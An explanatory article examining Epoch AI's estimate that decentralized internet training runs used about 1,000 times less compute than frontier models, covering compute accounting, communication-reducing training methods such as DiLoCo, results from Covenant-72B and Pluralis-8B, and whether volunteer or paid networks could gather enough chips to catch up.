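# Epoch AI's estimate of how far decentralized internet training lags frontier AI

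## What Epoch AI measured and what "1,000 times smaller" means

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers that several independent parties contribute and connect over the ordinary internet. The companies behind the leading models instead train in large data centers, where thousands of specialized chips exchange data over very fast links. A few startups, including Prime Intellect, Pluralis Research and Nous Research, want to show that scattered machines can do the same job, and they have already produced models with billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

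Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps public databases of AI models and the computing power used to train them. On 29 December 2025 it published *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, an article by its co-founder and chief executive, Jaime Sevilla. He found that the largest decentralized models had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the day. He judged a decentralized training run of frontier size technically feasible, but thought it unlikely that anyone would gather enough chips for one this decade. The question also matters for regulation, since governments can watch a few giant data centers far more easily than thousands of small ones.

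The article is a newsletter essay that relies mostly on other people's evidence. Sevilla and his colleagues went through more than 100 papers on decentralized training and released an annotated database of them. Jaeho Lee and Venkat Somala collected the data for the charts, which follow decentralized projects back to 2020. The article's one performance score comes from results that the model's own developers reported. Several of the people Sevilla thanks for comments, such as Arthur Douillard and Max Ryabinin, invented methods that the article reviews. Their expertise probably helped with the technical detail, but they also had a stake in the field.

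### Two things called "decentralized"

Epoch AI has used "decentralized" for two different arrangements. One is multi-site training, in which a single company trains a model across several of its own data centers, usually connected by dedicated fiber. The other is training over the internet, which the startups pursue. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) wrote that policy debates often conflate the two. They proposed "distributed" for training across distant sites with a central coordinator, and "decentralised" for training on community-provided machines without one. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, respectively.

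No project yet meets the second definition if it is taken strictly. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralized. Most networks still had a server that merged the model's updates, or an organization that told each machine what to do. In practice, the difference between INTELLECT-1 and GPT-4.5 is who supplies the computers.

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published two months before the internet article, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov studied decentralized training by companies. They sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites next to existing American gas power plants and joined by 4,800 km of fiber. They found it feasible and estimated that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. They still expected companies to prefer single large campuses and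 to link distant sites only when they could not get enough power in one place.

Little of that applies to training over the internet. The links in the 10-gigawatt design carry 6 petabits per second, whereas Epoch AI puts a typical consumer upload connection at around 60 megabits per second, a hundred million times slower. Decentralized projects therefore depend on methods that reduce how much data the machines must send each other. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues left a precise estimate of the largest possible decentralized run to future work. Sevilla's December article is an attempt at one.

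### How to count the computation in a training run

Epoch AI compares models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write the large totals in shorthand, where 6e22 means a 6 followed by 22 zeros.

For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

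A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token, as Epoch AI explains in its database documentation. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four. If training repeats the same data, the tokens are counted again each time. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

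Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 1e10 parameters and 1e12 tokens gives 6e22 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI uses.

The formula needs two numbers that the largest companies mostly don't disclose. When they are missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed achieved in training, typically 30 to 50%. When the hardware is also undisclosed, it infers compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI uses three grades of confidence for its records, with 90% ranges that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way.

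Whichever method applies, the count covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Those experiments can cost a large company more than the run itself.

### The gap between runs

Sevilla named INTELLECT-1, Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model, and Nous Research's Consilience 40B as the largest models produced by decentralized pretraining. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that training each of these models took between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, with INTELLECT-1 at the low end. The frontier model in the comparison is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates took 5e26 FLOP. It was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings.

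The ratio between the two is about 830 at the top of the decentralized range and about 8,300 at the bottom. So "1,000 times" is a rounded figure for the largest decentralized runs at the time. For INTELLECT-1, the run that Sevilla analyzes most closely, the gap was ten times as large.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the Grok 4 figure. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 (one H100-hour is an hour's work by one Nvidia H100 chip). It based this on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It describes xAI's public statements as often vague and the uncertainty as significant. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by a factor of three, the 830 could be anything from about 280 to 2,500. An error of that size would not be unusual. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 as 2.1e26 FLOP in its table of compute trends but 6.4e25,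 less than a third as much, in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

The choice of Grok 4 for the comparison matters more than any error in the estimate of its training compute. The table below divides Epoch AI's training compute figures by each end of the decentralized range.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to largest decentralized run (6e23) | Ratio to INTELLECT-1 (6e22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
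| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 830 | 8,300 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 580 | 5,800 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1e26 | 350 | 3,500 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | 55 | 550 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 35 | 350 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4e24 | 6 | 57 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the world's best models when Anthropic released it, but it used about a fifteenth of the training compute of Grok 4. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Sevilla and three colleagues observed that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the compute of GPT-4. They thought GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, had probably used less than GPT-4.5.

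They argue that the companies could gain more by spending on post-training, the phase after pretraining in which a model practices tasks such as solving mathematics problems. New post-training methods let them cut pretraining by roughly a factor of ten and keep the same performance. OpenAI could not yet apply those methods at the scale of GPT-4.5 and could not wait because of competition, so it applied them to a smaller model.

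Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6e25 FLOP. If GPT-5 was near that ceiling, the largest decentralized run was only about 100 times smaller than OpenAI's best model. The factor of 1,000 is still correct, because it compares the run with the most compute anyone had put into a model rather than with what a leading model required at the time. The smaller gap may not last, since the same four writers expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

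DeepSeek-V3, in the last row of the table, was a strong model with openly available weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its final training run was only six times the size of the largest decentralized one.

### The gap between networks

Sevilla also compared computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations performed each second. The largest active decentralized network he found was Covenant AI's Templar, which was then training a 72-billion-parameter model at an effective speed of 9e17 FLOP/s. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which Epoch AI used as its example of a frontier data center, is roughly 300 times as fast, at about 3e20 FLOP/s.

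Templar's speed is what the network was achieving, according to Sevilla, while Fairwater's is theoretical. The Fairwater figure assumes that training would use 30% of the chips' peak speed and that the chips would calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the more common 16-bit numbers but faster to process. A more cautious assumption on either point would lower the ratio.

The gap between the networks is smaller than the gap between the runs because the decentralized side had more unused capacity relative to its largest run. If both networks ran for 100 days, Templar, at 9e17 FLOP/s, would finish with about 8e24 FLOP, thirteen times the largest decentralized run to date, and Fairwater would finish with about 2.6e27, five times Grok 4. But no decentralized project had sustained Templar's speed for 100 days on one model, since the largest run used only 6e23 FLOP. The run gap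 is therefore the sounder measure of what these projects had accomplished by December 2025, while the network gap is a guess at what they could do next.

### How many years behind, and how good

Epoch AI's database also shows when models first reached these amounts of compute. The first model above 6e22 FLOP is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, from October 2019. The first two above 6e23 are language models from 2021, Google's FLAN 137B in September and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG in October. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, is within the decentralized range at 3.1e23.

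So in December 2025 the largest decentralized run was the size of a frontier run from about four years earlier. This lag is consistent with the factor of 830, because a frontier that grows about fivefold a year takes a little over four years to grow that much. INTELLECT-1 was five years behind when Prime Intellect released it in 2024.

This lag is in the size of training runs. The lag in ability may differ because training methods improve, so a given number of operations produced a better model in 2025 than in 2021. To compare abilities directly, Sevilla used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from what Epoch AI counts as 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them, and good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's score most. Scores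 are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a ten-point gap is meant to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

Using the results its developers reported, Epoch AI calculated that INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on the index. That is 32 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the same year, and 52 below GPT-5. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models now lead the index.

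Sevilla relies on a single comparison to judge how much of INTELLECT-1's deficit comes from decentralization rather than the small size of the run. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time and gets a similar score. He takes this as a sign that the methods that let INTELLECT-1 train over slow connections reduced its quality only modestly.

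The comparison favors INTELLECT-1 because Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field, so a general-purpose model with the same compute might well have scored higher. INTELLECT-1 also has more than six times as many parameters as the model it matches, which fits the observation by Kryś and colleagues that decentralized models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. They add that the projects had mostly aimed to show that such training was possible and had not yet tried to get the best performance out of it.

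## Whether the internet can carry a frontier-scale run

When many machines train one model, they have to keep their copies in sync. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each node (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every batch, the nodes exchange gradients, which are the corrections to each parameter calculated from that batch, and all apply the average. A data center finishes each step, including the exchange, in under a second.

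Sevilla worked out how long the exchange would take over a 60 Mbps connection for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each node must send and receive one 32-bit number per parameter:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, requiring about 235,000 updates. If each update took eight days to synchronize, training would take about 5,000 years. A model could have only about 600 million parameters if each update had to synchronize within ten minutes.

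Sevilla considers two other obstacles less serious. One is that volunteers' machines differ in speed and drop out without warning. He thinks clever engineering can handle this, and cites SWARM, a 2023 system that routes work around slow or missing nodes. The other is trust between strangers, though he doesn't specifically explain why he considers it less serious. Two 2026 runs, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, have since provided some evidence on both.

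### Communicating less often and sending less

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the most important remedy, DiLoCo, in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every node starts from the same model and trains alone for a set number of "inner steps" on its own data.
2. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up what it learned during the round.
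3. The nodes average these differences and treat the result as a single large gradient. A second optimizer applies it to the shared model in one "outer step".

Douillard, Rush and colleagues explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that the second optimizer uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. This gives a much better model than plain averaging. The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality, so the nodes communicated up to 500 times less often. A 500-fold reduction would cut the time for the DeepSeek-sized model from 5,000 years to about ten.

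Nodes can also make each exchange smaller through quantization, which stores each number less precisely. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the data eightfold and the ten years to about 15 months. (Epoch AI says that using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers cuts the data two- to fourfold, which is right starting from 16 bits but not from the 32 bits it names.) Another method, sparsification, sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Sending only a quarter of the 4-bit numbers would reduce the total to about four months, ignoring the data needed to identify which numbers were sent.

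Both methods lose information, and error feedback recovers much of it. Each node saves what it left out and adds that to its next update before choosing what to send. A small correction that keeps recurring therefore grows until it is large enough to be sent.

SparseLoCo combines all of this with DiLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, as they report in *Covenant-72B* (2026). They divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which reduced a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

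In ordinary DiLoCo, the nodes stop training while they exchange the whole model. Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times while the nodes continue to train. This avoids a sudden peak in traffic and cuts much of the waiting time, though the total amount of data stays the same. Sevilla estimates the combined saving from DiLoCo, streaming and 4-bit numbers at about a hundredfold.

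### Splitting the model between nodes

In all these methods, every node must hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers for large models. Model parallelism avoids this by splitting the model across nodes. In the pipeline version, one node holds the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each node passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next, and gradients travel back.

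The nodes now have to communicate for every small batch, but communication grows more slowly than computation as models get larger. If a layer is twice as wide, its nodes send twice as much data and do four times as much computation. The SWARM paper calls this the square-cube law. Pluralis also compresses the activations by confining them to a small part of the space they could occupy, which cuts traffic by up to a hundredfold.

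Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues at Pluralis tested this in *Agora* (2026). They trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing nodes were mostly consumer graphics cards, and Pluralis added a small number of its own. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a comparable centralized setup with H100 chips. The model was only slightly worse than a centralized reference run.

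This is good evidence that unreliable home machines can train a model together. But the run was small, at about 2.6e22 FLOP, less than half the compute of INTELLECT-1. It also required 200 Mbps connections, faster than the 60 Mbps in Sevilla's example. Avraham and colleagues set that requirement because the exchange of updates failed more often in tests at 50 and 100 Mbps.

Above that minimum, more bandwidth did not speed up the run. The contributors' chips and latency (the delay before data arrives) limited its speed. Wider layers make latency easier to hide, because each node computes for longer between messages. But home machines have little memory, so a larger model also needs more stages, and each extra stage adds delay.

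### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely. This suits the internet better than pretraining does because most of the computation goes into producing attempts, which a machine can do alone once it has a copy of the model. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, that copy may be a few updates old, often two to five, so machines can keep working while new parameters arrive.

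Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped post-train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. It discarded groups of attempts that gave no learning signal, such as those in which every attempt scored the same. That shifted even more of the work toward producing attempts, and the machines producing them used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

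Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from, so it can't replace the large pretraining run. Every machine also has to receive the updated parameters during training. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes sending about 9 GB to each computer every several minutes for a model with 8.3 billion parameters. At the same precision, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would be about 670 GB and take more than seven hours to send at 200 Mbps.

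### The cost of adding nodes

DiLoCo works less well as the number of nodes grows. Sevilla cites experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues in which going from one node to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, using N nodes reduces effective compute by a factor of 1.5 to the power log₈ N. For 10,000 nodes, that factor is about 6. A network of that size would need about 3e27 FLOP to match what a single data center could do with the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

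Sevilla calls the extrapolation naive, and it does extend to more than a thousand times the largest number of nodes measured. The penalty depends on the number of separate copies of the model, not the number of chips. With twenty well-equipped nodes, it would be only 1.8. Pooling a few small data centers is therefore more efficient than pooling thousands of homes.

The penalty may also shrink as the methods improve. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight independent groups of chips and matched standard training at each size. In a longer run, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with the standard method. Such averages vary by a few tenths from run to run, so a modest loss of efficiency could go unnoticed.

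Their version of DiLoCo also handles failures better, because no group waits for the others and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training. The real experiments used thousands of chips on Google's data-center network, so they provide little evidence about training over home connections.

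### Extrapolating from INTELLECT-1

Sevilla's case for frontier scale starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit quantization. Its nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for about 7 (Lidin and colleagues give 8.3). He estimates two improvements:

- 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would make each exchange eight times smaller, so a model eight times larger could synchronize in the same time. Under Chinchilla scaling, the rule that training data should grow in proportion to model size, that means 64 times the compute.
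- Streaming would hide the remaining communication behind computation. Sevilla calculates that this allows a model 2.7 times larger, rounds it down to 2, and gets another factor of 4 in compute.

He doesn't combine the two multipliers, but together they give 6e22 × 64 × 4, or about 1.5e25 FLOP. That is slightly less than GPT-4's training compute and about a thirtieth of Grok 4's.

Even this is too generous, because the two gains overlap. Finishing a larger run in the same number of days takes more chips, and more chips get through 100 steps sooner, which leaves less time to hide the communication. Sevilla allows for this when he estimates the gain from streaming, but he starts from the 38 minutes of the original model. For a model eight times larger, his own scaling rule reduces the 38 minutes to about 9, barely more than the 7 needed to synchronize. If n is the increase in model size, applying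 both improvements together gives:

38 × n^−0.7 = 7 × n ÷ 8, so n ≈ 9

A model nine times larger than INTELLECT-1 would use about 85 times the compute, or 5e24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training for longer on fewer chips would ease the limit.

By the same reasoning, a run the size of Grok 4 would need about 400 times less communication per parameter than INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B compressed its communication about 37 times more than INTELLECT-1 did. Combining that compression with 500 inner steps instead of 100 would reduce communication about 185-fold, and connections a little over twice as fast would make up the remaining difference. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out a frontier run over the internet, but such a run would need a combination of methods well beyond the one Sevilla worked through, and Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps, not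 every 500.

### Covenant-72B

The largest test so far is Covenant AI's run on its Templar network, which was still under way when Sevilla wrote. Lidin and colleagues published the results in March 2026. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8e23 FLOP.

INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B and earn rewards through a blockchain. A validator program measured whether each update improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, to catch anyone who copied an update instead of doing the work. The system scaled each accepted update so that no single one could dominate. These checks worked well enough to produce a good model, but one successful run doesn't show how well they would stop a determined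 saboteur.

In each round the nodes computed for 20 minutes and communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. For INTELLECT-1, whose model was one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. LLM360 K2 and Llama-2-70B are centrally trained models of similar size, and the compute figures come from the usual formula.

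| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.0e22 | 4.8e23 | 5.5e23 | 8.4e23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 and somewhat worse than Llama-2-70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the models differ in data and training recipe. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data since then could have hidden some of the performance lost to decentralization. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data in one data center.

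The network was also small, with an average of 16.9 nodes and at most 20 contributing to any round. Lidin and colleagues expected each node to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-center chips.

The 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for communication seems too short for the limits they give for each node, 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. With 146-fold compression, one node's update is about 2 GB, and every node downloads the updates of all the others. With 20 nodes, each would download about 37 GB per round, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps, and uploading its own update would take more than two minutes. The nodes would then spend only about 60% of their time computing. The reported time comes closer to fitting if the limits applied to each of a node's eight chips, but then each node would have had a 4-gigabit connection, far faster than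 most homes have.

Each node's download also grows with the number of nodes. With 1,000 nodes, each would have to fetch about 2,000 GB per round, so a much larger network would need another way to combine updates.

### Erdil's doubts and the case made by Pluralis

Sevilla's Epoch AI colleague Ege Erdil was far more pessimistic in March 2025, nine months before Sevilla's article. He told Transformer, for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. He stressed latency, since every connection adds a fixed delay and, over long distances, even the time light takes to travel through fiber matters. He thought training across several small data centers might work, and was unsure about reinforcement learning because researchers understood it less well.

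Alexander Long of Pluralis had argued the opposite in *Decentralized Training Looms* (July 2024), writing that no fundamental technical barrier stood in the way. His main evidence was a 1.3-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained over 200 Mbps connections with about a twofold slowdown. He answered the objection that home devices are too small by noting that one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes only about 2 GB, and that nodes can split a layer further if necessary. He thought even trillion-parameter models were possible if developers made them very deep, with many layers spread over many nodes.

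Long has a direct interest in the answer because his company, Pluralis, organizes decentralized training runs and wants networks of participants to own the resulting models. His proposal for very deep models also conflicts with the company's later experience. Avraham and colleagues found that adding stages increases the coordination needed for every small batch.

How much Erdil's point about latency matters depends on the training method. Nodes that exchange updates every 20 minutes, as in Covenant-72B, lose almost nothing to a delay of a tenth of a second. A pipeline across home computers incurs that delay at every stage, and latency was one of the limits on Pluralis-8B. Erdil was talking about frontier models, and Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, so it shows he was too pessimistic only if his doubts extended to models of 72 billion parameters.

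## Whether decentralized projects can gather enough chips to catch up

Sevilla extends the growth trend of decentralized training runs and asks whether their developers could find enough chips to sustain it. This is his main doubt about training frontier models over the internet.

### The growth trend

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which Sevilla reads as about 20 times a year. Frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 each year (20 ÷ 5), and the time needed to close it would be:

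years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A gap of 1,000 would close in 5.0 years, at the end of 2030. Sevilla gives five and a half years, which implies a gap of about 2,000, between the 830 for the largest decentralized run and the 8,300 for INTELLECT-1. The extra half-year matters because he concludes that decentralized runs won't catch up this decade. On the trend alone, a gap of 1,000 would close just as the decade ends.

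The growth rate of decentralized training is less certain than the gap. At 20 times a year, 600,000-fold growth takes only 4.4 years, but the period from 2020 to the end of 2025 could be five to almost six years long, depending on the month of the first project. If the growth took five years, the rate is 14 times a year and a 1,000-fold gap takes 6.6 years to close. If it took six, the rate is about 9 times a year and the gap takes about 11 years to close. The uncertainty in the frontier's growth rate matters less, since Epoch AI's 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year only moves the original answer between 4.3 and 5.7 years.

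The trend also starts from a very small base. If the endpoint is 6e23 FLOP, the first project used about 1e18 FLOP, and OpenAI used 300,000 times as much to train GPT-3 that same year. Much of the growth since then came from a one-time shift from tiny demonstrations to serious training runs.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Sevilla compares what a project would need with three existing pools of equipment. The largest is the world's stock of AI chips, which he estimates at 15.7 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100). The largest data centers of the time held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total.

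A frontier run needs only a small part of that stock. Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running about 100,000 H100s for 100 days. That many chips would be 0.65% of the total. Even with the sixfold loss of efficiency that Sevilla extrapolates for 10,000 nodes, the share would be about 4%.

The difficulty is finding idle chips and owners willing to lend them. Sevilla suggests that a significant fraction of the chip stock could be idle for long periods, but he gives no measurement. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was probably in use too, by smaller AI companies, services running open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

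Supply has tightened since, and Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. Owners of large blocks of good chips therefore have customers who pay well, so a decentralized project would have to match those offers or use hardware those customers don't want.

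Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report on a decentralized training run, puts the rental price of eight Nvidia B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. At that price, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the compute used for Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion, not counting any loss from decentralization. Participants who already own their machines might accept less, but they would still want their electricity paid for.

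Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can use their chips themselves or rent them out.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both rates are lower than the fivefold annual growth of frontier training runs, so a project with a constant share of the world's chips would fall further behind.

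### Folding@home and willing volunteers

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. It is the largest project of its kind to date, with a peak speed of 2.43e18 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the training compute of GPT-4.

Folding@home peaked in April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic gave people an unusually good reason to help, and then declined. A training run would need to sustain that peak level for months. Protein simulations are also easier to distribute than AI training because each computer can work on its own piece with little communication, so slow connections and old processors are less of a problem. On the other hand, Folding@home mostly does 32-bit arithmetic. Modern graphics cards are usually at least twice as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the same machines could do more than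 the comparison suggests.

Thousands of people will contribute a graphics card to train AI, but nobody has shown that millions would. Pluralis attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to an earlier run that trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. For the later Pluralis-8B run, Avraham and colleagues report an average of about 170,000 tokens per second. That works out to 8.8e15 FLOP/s, about 1/280 of Folding@home's peak. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 6,600 networks running at that rate.

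### Bitcoin and the problem of payment

Bitcoin is a better guide to how much hardware people will contribute for money. Its "miners" earn bitcoins by running machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The network runs at 943 exahashes per second, where an exahash is a billion billion attempts at the puzzle. Epoch AI multiplied that speed by the mining company IREN's cost of $30 million for each exahash per second, and so valued the miners' equipment at about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model with about 3e27 FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

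This compares only money. Bitcoin miners use chips designed solely for mining, which can't train AI models. On IREN's assumptions, these machines account for about $19 million of each $30 million, and the remaining $11 million pays for power equipment and buildings, much of which miners could reuse. At IREN's figure of 15 megawatts per exahash per second, the whole Bitcoin network would draw about 14 gigawatts. That would be enough electricity for a training network far larger than the gigawatt site in Sevilla's comparison, but someone would have to buy the AI chips.

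Miners can also sell their bitcoins in a large, established market. Decentralized training projects often pay participants in their own tokens, which hold their value only while buyers have confidence in the project. Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, had this problem in April 2026, when its token fell by about 15%. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* describes how Covenant AI left the network that month after a dispute over control. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of using large token sales to pressure the team. Dare said the team would continue decentralized training elsewhere.

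Bittensor lost the team behind its largest model because of this dispute between the people running the network, whereas Sevilla's optimism about trust concerned strangers sharing one.

### How long the growth could last

From Folding@home and Bitcoin, Sevilla concludes that the largest decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger. With longer runs as well, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. He expects this to leave room for three to six more years of fast growth, but his own figures give a shorter time:

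ln(50) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years

ln(5,000) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

Decentralized runs growing 20 times a year would therefore reach these limits between spring 2027 and late 2028. The article's estimate of three to six years would be right if they grew 4 times a year. Sevilla probably used the rate at which the gap shrinks, which is 4 times a year, instead of the rate at which decentralized runs grow. The article still gave three to six years in June 2026.

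Correcting this strengthens his main conclusion. After 2.8 years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would use about 5e28 FLOP, 16 times the Bitcoin-sized limit of 3e27. If decentralized training stopped growing at the size of Folding@home, frontier runs would be using about 200 times as much compute by then. In both cases, the projects would reach their size limit before they caught up.

Two things could narrow the remaining gap. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so $30 billion would buy roughly twice as much computing power by late 2028. Frontier growth might also slow because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total only until they use most of it. Even if frontier runs grew only 3.3 times a year from the start, they would still be about five times larger than the Bitcoin-sized limit.

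Sevilla's range for network size, growth of 30 to 3,000 times, doesn't fit Templar's speed of 9e17 FLOP/s. Folding@home's peak was only about 3 times as fast, and a gigawatt site would be 300 to 400 times as fast. The range fits a network running at about 1e17 FLOP/s. Sevilla may have had a slower network than Templar in mind, since he mentions Prime Intellect's as an example here.

The figure for Templar may be too high. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts the number of chips behind Covenant-72B at about 160. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2.25e15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, so 160 of them would have a combined peak of 3.6e17 FLOP/s, well below the speed Sevilla says the network was achieving. At the usual 30 to 50% of peak, they would run at 1.1e17 to 1.8e17 FLOP/s. The Fairwater data center would then be about 2,000 times as fast as Templar instead of 300.

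### The forecast after one year

Growth of 20 times a year from 6e23 FLOP implies a decentralized run of about 1.2e25 FLOP by December 2026. The largest decentralized run known to have finished that year, Covenant-72B, used 4.8e23 FLOP, which is 1/25 of what the trend implied and slightly less than the largest run of 2025. The other projects of 2026 were smaller, unfinished, or organized differently.

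| Project | Status | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Completed | 4.8e23 |
| Pluralis-8B | Completed | 2.6e22 |
| Orion-100B | Stopped after about two days | 6.6e20 |
| Teutonic-I | Completed through a competition, without pooled training | Not published |
| Teutonic's trillion-parameter model | Announced for May 2026, no known completed run | None known |
| Teutonic-II | Not yet pretrained in August 2026 | None |

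The most ambitious plan came from the part of Bittensor that had produced Covenant-72B. After Covenant AI left, other participants continued there under the name Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says they planned a trillion-parameter run for the second half of May. The model they finished that summer had 8.6 billion parameters.

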